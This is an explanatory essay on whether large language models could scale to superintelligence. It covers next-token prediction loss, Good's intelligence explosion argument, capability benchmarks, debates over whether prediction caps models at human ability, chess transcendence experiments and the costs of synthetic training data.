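# Whether Large Language Models Scale to Superintelligence, and How Hard the Missing Parts Would Be to Add

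## What is being asked when people ask whether LLMs will become superintelligent?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers first train to predict the next fragment of a text and then, usually, train further to do tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans across nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built such a system, and researchers disagree about whether LLMs could lead to one. Some argue that a model trained on human writing will stay near human ability and cannot improve itself for long. Others reply that learning by prediction does not limit a model to human ability, or that engineers can add whatever turns out to be missing. Much of the disagreement comes from the wording. "LLM" can mean a bare text predictor or a large system that contains one, and there is more than one way to "become"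 superintelligent.

### From text prediction to agents

LLMs read and write text in tokens, which are words or word fragments. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. During pretraining, the first training stage, developers start with random weights (the network's adjustable numbers), run a very large body of text through the model, and repeatedly adjust the weights to raise the probabilities of the tokens that came next in the text. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes the hope behind this procedure, which is that regularities the model learns from one text should help it predict others.

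The quantity that pretraining pushes down is the loss, the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the true next token:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is all the tokens before it, and $T$ is the number of tokens. If a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the negative natural logarithms are about 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, and the loss is their mean, 1.39. People often convert the loss into perplexity, which is $\exp(L)$. Here the perplexity is exactly 4, which means the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. Loss is therefore log-perplexity, and lower is better. Greene uses base-2 logarithms, which gives the loss in bits (2 per token here) and shows that prediction and compression are the same task, since a better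 predictor can store the same text in fewer bits. The loss never reaches zero on ordinary text because people's writing is not fully predictable.

The formula contains no term for truth or usefulness. A model lowers its loss by giving high probability to whatever the writer wrote, including any mistakes.

A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. To generate text, a program samples a token from the model's probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A base model continues whatever text it is given. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions, as if continuing an exam paper.

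Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining. Developers show the model examples of good answers, and they use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and training strengthens whatever led to a reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an automatic check decides which attempts earn a reward, for example by testing a program or comparing a sum with the known answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) credits reinforcement learning with the gains in coding and mathematics, and notes that it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Developers also use synthetic data, which is training data produced by AI systems. A successful attempt or a synthetic proof need not resemble anything a person has written, so an argument about the limits of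 human text does not automatically apply to post-training.

Most of the recent results come from agents. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes an agent in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* as a model inside a piece of software, called the scaffold, that gives it tools and manages the loop between them. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and pastes the output into the text, and the model continues from there, over many steps. The network still only predicts tokens, but the system can search the web, run an experiment, read the error message and try again. People who call LLMs "autocomplete" are picturing the base model, and their description is accurate but leaves out most of what an agent can do.

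### Good's argument and the question of speed

The idea that machine intelligence might far surpass our own is much older than LLMs. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that the result would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind, and that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make.

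Good's definition does imply better designs, because a machine that beats every human at everything intellectual also beats every human at designing machines. An explosion requires the further premise that each improvement makes the next one about as easy to find, or easier. Suppose the first new generation takes a year. If each later generation takes half as long as the one before, an unlimited number fits into two years. If each takes twice as long, the first ten take 1,023 years. Both cases fit Good's definition. Yudkowsky, who opens *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* with Good's paragraph, treats the returns on reinvesting intelligence in this way as an open problem.

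Good's other expectations have a mixed record. *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, on organism.earth, includes his forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not be built within the twentieth century, which did not happen. It also includes his view that such a machine would need to be "ultraparallel", and the chips that train LLMs are massively parallel. Good also held that designers would first have to understand more about the human brain, human thought or both. Developers instead produced LLMs by training networks on text, and they still understand rather little of what goes on inside them.

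The process in Good's argument is now called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. It can be fast or slow. "Foom" is slang for the extreme case, in which it speeds up so much that superintelligence follows human-level AI within days to months. Smith (2026) reports in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco centres on an event of this sort.

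Whether AI reaches superintelligence and how fast it gets there are separate questions, but arguments about one are often mistaken for arguments about the other. Smith summarises the technologist Ramez Naam's case against an imminent intelligence explosion: AI automates only short stretches of the research process, each gain in capability yields a smaller speedup than the last, faster progress needs exponentially more computing power and money, and the pace has shown no sign of picking up. These points are all about pace, so a reader could accept them and still expect superintelligence in thirty years. Conversely, someone who is certain that a better design will overtake LLMs may also expect this to happen suddenly.

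### Two yardsticks, and the state of the models in December 2026

Much of the evidence on both questions uses one of two units. One is the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, 2025) introduced this measure. METR timed human experts on two existing collections of tasks and 66 new, shorter tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI models. For each model, METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

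In a two-hour time horizon, the two hours are how long the tasks take people. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being even on each one. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people in the comparison are skilled but new to the project, like a freelancer or a new hire. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR finds that agents do worse on messier work.

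How much worse is in dispute. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data from inside OpenAI and Google, at 80% reliability instead of 50%. The extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

The Epoch Capabilities Index merges many benchmark results into one score per model. It comes from the research group Epoch AI, which developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and it combines 41 benchmarks by the count in Epoch AI's *Overview*. The difficulty it gets round is that any single benchmark stops being informative once good models score near 100%. The formula, in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different papers:

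$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

$C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, which is its index score, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is the steepness of that benchmark. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch estimates all three together from models' benchmark scores. Steepness varies a lot. Raising a model's score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on the machine-learning test WeirdML but only about 13 on the puzzle test ARC-AGI.

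The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, there is no maximum, and only differences between scores are meaningful. When the index launched, a five-point gain was associated with roughly a doubling of the METR time horizon. Epoch warns that developers can tune models to particular benchmarks, which inflates those models' scores.

Neither the index nor the time horizon has a level that counts as superintelligence. The index compares models with one another. The time horizon is based on tasks for which someone has measured or estimated how long a human takes. A longer horizon therefore shows that a model can finish longer pieces of human work, but does not directly show that it can do work no human could.

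As of December 2026, the strongest public models include Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and their abilities are very uneven. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. METR's earlier set of tasks was unreliable for measuring time horizons above 16 hours, and the November update added tasks that take people far longer. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that before its release in November, Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in black hole physics, designed three working electronic devices and turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours. AI has also settled famous open problems in mathematics and can control robots,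 including on tasks for which it had no explicit training. Yet Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, finds Fable 5.2 no better than a cheaper model for most everyday purposes, and worse for editing. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried both models and four others on real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard for an Epoch employee. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Systems like these outperform experts at some things but fall short of a competent colleague at others, so they are not yet superintelligent as defined above.

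### Four claims under one question

"LLMs will become superintelligent" can stand for any of the following.

- (a) **Pretraining alone.** More text, bigger networks and more computing power, with next-token prediction as the only training, produce superintelligence.
- (b) **Today's recipe.** Pretraining plus the kinds of post-training already in use, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards among them, gets there when developers scale it up.
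- (c) **An LLM with new parts.** The recipe stalls short of superintelligence, but an LLM with one or more additions does not.
- (d) **A successor.** LLMs fall short even with additions, but they become good enough at AI research to invent something that does not.

Two candidates for the new parts come up often. One is continual learning, which means gaining lasting knowledge and skill during use after training. The other is better data efficiency, which means gaining more skill from the same amount of data or experience. People learn a language from far fewer words than an LLM needs.

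Someone can easily reject (a) and accept (c) or (d). They might argue that pretraining alone will not produce superintelligence, however large the model, because a base model stops learning when its training stops. A superintelligence would have to master problems that no training text covers and remember what it learned from one day to the next. But the same person might see the lack of lasting memory as an engineering problem that large, well-funded teams are working on, and conclude that an LLM with continual learning could become superintelligent. They might also think that if those teams fail, a hundred thousand LLM agents running experiments around the clock might find a design that succeeds. This person could say both that LLMs are a dead end and that superintelligence is coming, without contradiction.

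*Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?* is a real example that comes close to this. It appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that warns of human extinction, and its answer is "It isn't clear". The book's warning does not depend on the answer being yes. Its authors expect the field to keep overcoming obstacles, and they add that other approaches may succeed soon even if LLMs do not. None of the four claims covers that last possibility, since people could discover a different approach without help from LLMs.

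The same page shows why the border between (b) and (c) keeps moving. Critics used to object that LLMs think in a single pass and cannot carry out long chains of reasoning. Developers then trained models to write out such chains, review them and extend them. A few years ago this training would have counted as a new part, but it now belongs to the standard recipe. A sceptic who predicted that LLMs would stall without something new and an optimist who predicted they would not stall can therefore both believe they were right. Below, (b) means the recipe as it stands in December 2026.

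The border between (c) and (d) is also fuzzy. If engineers replace half of the network's architecture but keep pretraining on text, opinions will differ about whether the result is still an LLM. The label matters much less than who makes the discoveries. Claim (c) can come true through human engineering alone, while (d) requires LLMs to do original research well, so it depends on their performance on open-ended work.

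Evidence against one claim often doesn't affect the others. If the loss kept falling but ability stopped rising with it, that would count against (a), but (b) might still be true. If superintelligence requires learning on the job, showing that LLMs can never do this in their present form would refute (b) but not (c). Showing that LLMs do not lead to superintelligence at all also requires refuting (d), by arguing either that they will remain poor AI researchers or that there is nothing better for them to find.

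## Does a model trained to predict human text stop at human ability?

The simplest objection to claim (a), that pretraining alone leads to superintelligence, is that people wrote the training text. A model that learns to continue human writing should end up writing like a human, perhaps a very good one, and it is hard to see how it would do better. Roger Dearnaley develops this objection at length in *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* (2023), an essay on the forum LessWrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued earlier that year that the objection rests on a mistake about what prediction involves.

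### The missing superhuman authors

Dearnaley imagines a network big enough to simulate, in a single pass, a person with an IQ of 1000. IQ scores mean little at that level, so he defines the figure as about ten times the computation needed to simulate someone with an IQ of 100. After pretraining on the web, the model would use its spare capacity to portray ordinary people more accurately than any novelist or actor could. It would never portray anyone with an IQ of 1000, because no such person wrote any of its training data.

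Dearnaley allows for one kind of superhuman output. Groups of people produced much of the best text, such as scientific papers and Wikipedia articles, by drafting, arguing and revising over a long time. A capable enough model could write to that standard in one pass, which nobody can do. He thinks this ability would be valuable but would eventually stop improving.

The model might also extrapolate, by learning how writing changes as ability rises and continuing the trend. Its training text comes from people of many ability levels, up to an IQ of about 160, with less and less text towards the top. Dearnaley guesses, without experimental evidence, that extrapolation would probably reach 180, maybe 200 and perhaps 220, and he allows 240 for the sake of argument. He expects it to stop working eventually because the higher-order effects of greater intelligence leave fewer traces in human text.

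A model can most easily infer that a more intelligent author would be faster and make fewer mistakes. Human text contains plenty of correct work, so the model only has to leave out the errors. It is a little harder to infer greater skill, such as a larger vocabulary, mastery of more fields, and reliable success on problems that weaker authors solve only occasionally. Examples of this are rarer, but the model can compare average writers with excellent ones.

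New abilities are harder to infer from human text. If no human can solve a problem, the text contains no successful attempt, so the success rate is zero from IQ 100 to IQ 160, with no sign of where it would start to rise. Dearnaley accepts that most abilities look gradual when researchers measure them on a sensible scale, but he doubts that all of them do. Interactions between new abilities are harder still to infer, because one has to know the abilities first, and there are many combinations (ten abilities make 45 pairs). A superhuman author at full strength would also have had superhuman teachers, colleagues and books. The cleverest person alive in 1600 could not have written a modern physics paper, which depends on four centuries of other people's work. A model that simulates one genius among ordinary people lacks that superhuman culture. Dearnaley expects these higher-order effects to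 matter more than speed and accuracy.

He then calculates what it would take to have such models write the training text for smarter ones, and concludes that progress by this route may be slow, but not that superhuman AI is impossible. In a postscript, he makes an exception for mathematics and perhaps coding, where a machine can check the answers.

The whole argument assumes that whatever a base model can do, it does by simulating some author.

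### Prediction can be harder than writing

*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) argues that training a model to predict human text does not limit it to human ability. Suppose a web page lists numbers, each followed by its two prime factors, with lines like "8633, 89, 97". The person writing the list can pick two primes, multiply them and put the product first, but a model predicting the line sees 8633 first and has to work out 89. The smaller factor must be below the square root of 8633, which is about 93, and there are 24 primes in that range. If the model spreads its probability evenly over them, its loss on the right one (the negative log-probability) is ln 24, or about 3.18. If it can factor the number, the loss falls to nearly zero. Training therefore rewards factoring, even if the person who made the list could not factor anything.

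Yudkowsky gives a more extreme example, a page of hashes, each followed by its original text. A hash function turns a text into a short scrambled string, and cryptographers design such functions so that nobody can work backwards from the string to the text. Anyone can make this page by starting with the texts, but predicting each text from its hash would mean breaking the function.

Ordinary writing can also be harder to predict than to write, though the difference is smaller. Scientists write the results section of a paper by reading their instruments. A model that predicts those results before seeing them needs to understand the chemistry or biology, possibly better than the scientists did. A news story may report an event that nobody foresaw. As one reader of the essay pointed out, texts often give an outcome before the events that led to it, so a model has to infer those events from the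 outcome, while the writer already knew them. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a newsletter essay, uses the same argument against the belief that LLMs can't surpass the smartest human writers.

So training on human text does not limit the objective to human ability. Yudkowsky does not claim that real models come close to the best possible prediction, and he says outright that GPT will not factor numbers of any significant size.

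### A hard task does not make a capable learner

Yudkowsky also wrote that GPT's training task is harder than being a human, and this claim drew the sharpest criticism in the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. One critic agreed that the prediction task isn't capped at human ability but rejected the comparison, arguing that what a loss function rewards in principle reveals very little about what a system will learn. Some people try to predict lottery numbers, but the impossibility of that task is no evidence of how clever they are. Human brains also face an open-ended prediction task, yet they only reach human-level ability. According to the theory of predictive coding, the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory inputs, which *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* calls a very close analogue of next-token training.

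Another reply used a game of rock paper scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. But a learner can win a third of the time by ignoring the encrypted message and playing at random, without learning any cryptography.

Yudkowsky answered that he was only rebutting the claim that training on human text cannot produce more than human ability. His critic agreed that this claim is wrong. The remaining disagreement was about how much follows from that, and some commenters thought very little does. One saw no reason to believe that networks of realistic size, trained on a realistic amount of text, would ever predict well enough for the hard examples to matter.

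A later defence argues from the slope of the loss rather than the best possible score. If a model of roughly human ability could still lower its loss by reasoning better about chemistry, the small adjustments of training still push it that way. This suggests taking Yudkowsky's examples of scientific results and news seriously, but not his example of inverting a hash. Training can improve a model's understanding of chemistry by degrees because even partial understanding makes its predictions somewhat better, whereas a partial idea of how to invert a hash doesn't improve them at all. How far training gets with scientific results and news depends on the size of the network, the data and the computing power.

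A model can also beat humans at next-token prediction without matching them at much else. *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction* reports an experiment in which people guessed the next token of ordinary text. They did consistently worse than Fairseq-125M, a small model about as good as GPT-1, both in how often their first guess was right and in perplexity. Yet GPT-1 was far below human level at nearly everything people care about. A large part of the loss comes from tokens nobody needs to predict, such as the next word of a random web page.

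### Predicting an event and predicting a forecaster

People in this dispute often conflate what the training objective rewards, what the model learns in training, and what prompting or post-training elicits from it. A model can have more ability than it shows because prompting or post-training may not elicit all of it.

A base model might be trained on enough text about a central bank to support a sound estimate of a 70% chance that the bank will cut interest rates next week. If a news report from the day after the meeting begins "The bank announced that it would", the best prediction for the next word is "cut", with a probability of 0.7. If a column by an analyst who is usually too cautious begins "I expect the bank to", the best prediction may be "hold", with a probability of 0.8. To minimize its loss, the model must get both distributions right. It then has a better forecast than the analyst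 but still reproduces the analyst's mistake, because the column will probably contain it.

Dearnaley's argument applies to the column, and Yudkowsky's applies to the news report. The training text contains no columns by superhuman writers, but it contains many records of real events, whose outcomes the writers did not invent. The pseudonymous writer janus, quoted in the comments, wrote that the most a dataset can teach is "the conditional structure of the universe" that its contents jointly imply, and added that this may not be easy to extract.

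A model can sometimes predict an outcome better by simulating a person who reasons about it step by step than by predicting it directly. Another reply to Yudkowsky compared these two methods for predicting how a news story ends. Direct prediction can use patterns that nobody has put into words, while simulating a person lets the model use reasoning steps that help it for the same reasons they help people. Where simulation does better, some of the model's ability comes from copying human thought, and Dearnaley's argument applies more strongly to that part.

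dxu and habryka also discussed hidden ability in *Goal oriented cognition in "a single forward pass"*, on LessWrong. dxu suggested that an LLM would have to reach human-level intelligence internally before its output matched human output. habryka replied that it would develop many vastly superhuman capabilities, such as memory for facts, next-token prediction and speed at writing code. These are real advantages, though memory and speed belong to the orders that Dearnaley already concedes.

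Forecasting is a better test because no author knows the answer in advance. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on standard forecasting questions. Most of them are specialised systems from forecasting startups, but he puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude only about six months behind. The remaining challenges he lists include conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. AI systems can therefore now predict events better than the human forecaster, but this doesn't settle how much of the skill comes from pretraining, because these systems also have post-training and software built for forecasting.

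Asking a model for an outcome works when the answer is a record of something, but less well when the answer is a theory that nobody has thought of. Given the heading of a physics paper dated 2050, a base model predicts the text most likely to follow it, which on today's web is probably science fiction. Dearnaley's gap remains for original ideas. Reinforcement learning offers a way around it because the model also learns from its own exploration, as McGoldrick (2026) points out in *Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors*.

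One commenter in the same discussion described an argument by the AI researcher Yann LeCun that a model with superhuman next-token prediction may still be unable to write a long text. During pretraining, every earlier token comes from the data, but when the model generates text, it continues from its own output. If it writes that a chess player captured the queen when nobody did, it continues as if the capture had happened, and the text drifts further from anything the model has seen. In the simplest version of the argument, each token has an independent chance $e$ of a fatal error, so the chance of producing $n$ tokens without one is $(1-e)^n$. With $e = 0.001$, this is 37% after 1,000 tokens and about 1 in 22,000 after 10,000.

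The weak point in LeCun's drift argument is the assumption that errors are fatal. Another commenter observed that people notice and fix mistakes as they write, and a system that does the same can keep going. ChatGPT was bad at this in 2023, when the commenter who presented LeCun's argument found that it almost never changed an illegal chess move when asked to check it. Agents in 2026 run for many hours, including 30 hours for Fable 5.2's work on Fermat's Last Theorem, so errors evidently do not pile up and derail them. These agents have had post-training on their own attempts, and they get error messages from their tools. The drift argument may still describe a base model writing alone.

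### Chess models that beat the players they learned from

Another reader of Yudkowsky's essay asked how good a model would get at chess if it were trained only on human games. The reader expected it to learn human chess and lose badly to Stockfish, a leading chess program. A year later, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment on a small scale in *Transcendence*.

Researchers used about a billion chess games that people played on the website Lichess in 2023 to train several networks of 50 million parameters to predict the game records character by character. For each network, they removed games by anyone rated above a set maximum of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The training data contained only the moves and the result, without the board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each network then played 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish, 100 at each of three levels. A network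 lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

The networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of roughly 1500, well above anyone in their training data. The network trained on players up to 1500 did not beat its limit. The first two also did so only at a low temperature, which is a setting that controls how a program picks from the model's probabilities. In its usual form, a temperature $\tau$ changes the probability $p(y)$ of each option to

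$$p_\tau(y) = \frac{p(y)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'} p(y')^{1/\tau}}$$

At $\tau = 1$ the program samples from the model's probabilities as they are. As $\tau$ approaches zero, it picks the most likely option almost every time.

Zhang and colleagues prove that in their idealised setting, a model cannot win at $\tau = 1$. If $k$ players contribute equally to the data on every position, a perfect predictor learns the average of their behaviour, $\bar f$, and its expected reward $R$ is the average of theirs:

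$$R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

An average cannot exceed the highest number in it, but a low temperature turns the average into a majority vote, which can. Suppose that in some position the players find the best move 40% of the time and otherwise split evenly among six bad moves, choosing each 10% of the time. Sampling at $\tau = 1$ gives the best move 40% of the time, like the players. This rises to 73% at $\tau = 0.5$ and almost 100% near zero, because the players choose the best move more often than any single bad one.

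The vote picks the wrong move when more players make the same mistake than find the best move. If 60% of players fall into the same trap and 40% find the best move, lowering the temperature to 0.5 cuts the chance of the best move to 31%, and near zero the model falls into the trap almost every time. Zhang and colleagues give a related explanation for the network that failed. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random slips, but that a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player with random slips. They found that moves in common positions vary less in the dataset with the higher rating limit, which is consistent with this explanation. However, they could only measure this for positions with more than a hundred recorded moves, and most middlegame positions occur once.

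The effect is modest. In games played by the network limited to 1000-rated players, the low temperature raised the average chance of winning, as estimated by Stockfish, from 37.8% to just under 40%. Most of the gain came from a few positions, presumably those where a typical player blunders. Stockfish's lowest level on Lichess is rated about 1500, so the reader's prediction about a match against Stockfish at full strength seems likely to hold. Zhang and colleagues warn that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not. They confirmed only the easiest kind of extrapolation on Dearnaley's scale.

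### Combining what different people know

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues went beyond averaging in a 2025 follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They created a world of fictional people, places and facts, so that no model could have seen the answers before. They then invented experts who each had some of the facts right and others wrong, generated text from every expert, and trained small language models on the mixture.

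The majority vote worked well when the experts' errors were independent. With 100 experts who each had 20% of the facts right, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly.

Real people often share the same misconceptions, and there a vote is no help. A model can still do better than any one source if experts write mostly about what they know. Imagine a lawyer and a doctor who are each always right in their own field and always wrong in the other's. If each writes only about their own field, a model that learns from both is right about everything, while each of them is right about half. For two experts $a$ and $b$, Abreu and colleagues prove that beating both in this way requires

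$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_x(f_a) - r_x(f_b))\,(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x))\big] > 0$$

where $r_x$ is how well an expert does on question $x$ and $g(a \mid x)$ is the share of the text about $x$ that comes from $a$. In words, whoever is better on a subject must tend to write more about it. In the experiments, models came close to perfect accuracy with enough experts, even though each had only 1% or 10% of the facts right. This is the sense in which every chatbot already beats every individual, since no person is competent in cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky at once.

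The hardest test used questions that no single expert could answer. A question might take two steps, such as finding the capital of the country where someone was born, when one expert knew the birthplace and another knew the capital. A model with a billion parameters got 34% of these right without writing out the middle step, compared with 20% for a baseline that guesses from simple word statistics. Rephrasing the training paragraphs in varied ways raised this to 37%. Letting the model write out the middle step raised it to over 60%, because each step is then a fact that some expert knew. So a model can answer a question that none of its sources could, but in this experiment it needed tens of thousands of worked examples of two-step questions and still often failed.

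Joining facts from separate fields goes beyond Dearnaley's first two orders, and some real discoveries consist of little more than that. But each fact the model joined was already in the text. Abreu and colleagues say their framework leaves out "skill discovery", in which a model gains a skill that none of its sources had. Dearnaley's case is strongest on skill discovery, which neither experiment tests.

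### When people no longer write all the text

By 2024, a reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* had called the original question academic, because developers were already adding synthetic data and other kinds of training to pretraining on human text. A LessWrong post from May 2026, *Implications Of Predicting The Next Token*, and a follow-up extend the predictor argument to text written by LLMs. In *Modern LLMs have tiny GPTs hidden inside them*, Chopra (2026) summarises their hypothesis that, because the internet is now full of LLM output, a model that predicts internet text well has probably learned small internal models of LLMs.

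Chopra tried a quick test of the idea with GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and Qwen3, a much newer base model from China. GPT-2 wrote a passage after each of 12 recent headlines, and both models then continued it. Chopra checked whether Qwen3's continuation looked more like GPT-2's or like Qwen3's own usual writing. A good predictor should match the style of whatever passage it continues, so a resemblance to GPT-2 could come from the passage alone, without any stored model of GPT-2. Twelve headlines and one pair of models are also very little evidence.

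Dearnaley's argument for a ceiling at human ability depends on the training set having no superhuman authors. Where AI systems now publish forecasts or proofs that people could not have produced, the next base model can learn from them as it does from any other text. Each text reflects only what its author could do, so training on it does not by itself take a model beyond that author's ability. But with enough resources, AI systems might produce the superhuman text that the human record lacks.

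## What would it cost to teach models from data beyond the human record?

Dearnaley argues in *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* that the cost of having AI systems write the missing superhuman text may rise so steeply that each generation of models takes longer to produce than the last. His calculation starts from a rule about how much text a network of a given size should learn from.

### The Chinchilla rule

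With a fixed amount of computing power, a developer can train a big network on a little text or a small network on a lot of it. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, looked for the best balance by training over 400 models. These had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters (another word for weights) and learned from 5 to 500 billion tokens. One formula described the final loss:

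$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. The second term is the loss added by the network's limited size, and the third is the loss added by the limited amount of text. $A$, $B$, $a$ and $b$ are constants estimated from the experiments.

Training takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations, so with a fixed amount of computation, doubling the network means halving the text. The loss is lowest when adding 1% more parameters would reduce it as much as adding 1% more tokens. Because $a$ and $b$ are similar, the network and the text should grow at about the same rate. A network twice as big should get twice the text, which takes four times the computation.

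Earlier advice was that a developer with ten times the computing power should make the network 5.5 times as big but use only 1.8 times the text. To test their own rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same computing power as another model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the text. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests. It had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which is the source of the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues later found in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) that the parameter counts in the original analysis were ambiguous by up to 15%. They repeated the analysis with three different counts, and the best ratio stayed near 20 each time.

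### From k times the ability to k² times the cost

On Dearnaley's computational scale, simulating someone with an IQ of 240 takes $k = 2.4$ times as much computation as simulating someone with an IQ of 100. The argument has four steps.

1. A model that can simulate authors $k$ times as capable needs at least $k$ times as many parameters.
2. By the Chinchilla rule, it should learn from $k$ times as much text. People have written nothing at that level, so models have to write it.
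3. Each token costs $k$ times as much to write, because the simulated author takes $k$ times the computation.
4. The total cost is therefore $k \times k = k^2$ times that of the previous level.

The worked example uses $k = 2.4$ because 240 is the highest IQ that Dearnaley allows for extrapolation from human text. The new text has to be 2.4 times the size of the internet, at 2.4 times the cost per token, so it costs 5.76 times as much as having simulated people of average ability write one internet. Developers didn't have to pay for the writing of the real internet, only for collecting and filtering it. By the same formula, the text for an IQ of 1000 costs as much as 100 such internets. Dearnaley suspects that the number of parameters may really grow as $k^2$. In that case the amount of text also grows as $k^2$ and the total cost as $k^4$, so the text for an IQ of 240 costs as much as 33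 internets.

Dearnaley thinks a similar law holds for any kind of AI. A mind $k$ times as capable needs $k$ times the processing power, and to reach its full potential it also needs knowledge developed by equally capable minds. If the amount of that knowledge grows as $k^\alpha$, the processing needed to produce it grows as $k^{1+\alpha}$. He is "pretty sure" that $\alpha$ is around 1 to 2. With $\alpha = 2$, the first step takes about 14 internets.

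### Whether each generation takes longer

A rising cost slows progress only if computing power fails to keep up. Suppose that the available computing power grows by a factor of $k^\beta$ from one generation to the next. The time per generation then changes by

$$\frac{k^{1+\alpha}}{k^{\beta}} = k^{1+\alpha-\beta}$$

The table shows what follows for $k = 2.4$ and $\alpha = 1$ if the first generation takes a year.

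| $\beta$ | Growth in computing power per generation | Time per generation | First five generations | Unlimited generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 times | grows 2.4 times | 56 years | never finish |
| 2 | 5.76 times | stays the same | 5 years | never finish |
| 3 | 13.8 times | shrinks 2.4 times | 1.69 years | 1.71 years |

In the last row, the times form the series $1 + 1/2.4 + 1/2.4^2 + \dots$, which sums to about 1.71. In theory this is a runaway explosion, even though the $k^2$ cost is the same as in the first row. The outcome depends on whether $\beta$ is larger or smaller than $1 + \alpha$. Researchers try to answer similar questions with data, using growth models of AI research.

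Dearnaley chooses $\beta = 1$ and calls this choice arbitrary and cherry-picked to get an interesting result. He expects computing power to grow much faster than that at first, exponentially in $k$, and then a requirement that grows as $k^2$ would hardly matter. The value of 1 is a guess about a later stage, when chips approach the physical limits on processing power per atom and the speed of light limits how fast their parts can communicate. After that, more computing power requires turning more of the planet into computers. So even if every step is right, the argument implies a slowdown after hardware has become about as good as physics allows, rather than just above human level. That could leave room for a great deal of progress.

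The value of $\alpha$, the limit of 240 and the link between ability and parameters are also guesses. Only the Chinchilla rule is based on experiments, which measured loss on ordinary text.

### What the calculation takes for granted

The $k^2$ law is less of a new burden than it seems, because a network with $k$ times the parameters and $k$ times the text already takes $k^2$ times the computing power to train, whether people or a model wrote the text. A model with $N$ parameters takes about $2N$ operations to write a token and $6N$ to train on one, so writing the text for another model of the same size adds only about a third to the computing needed for training, if each token is written once. If the model generates ten tokens of notes and drafts for every token it keeps, the writing takes over three times as much computing as the training.

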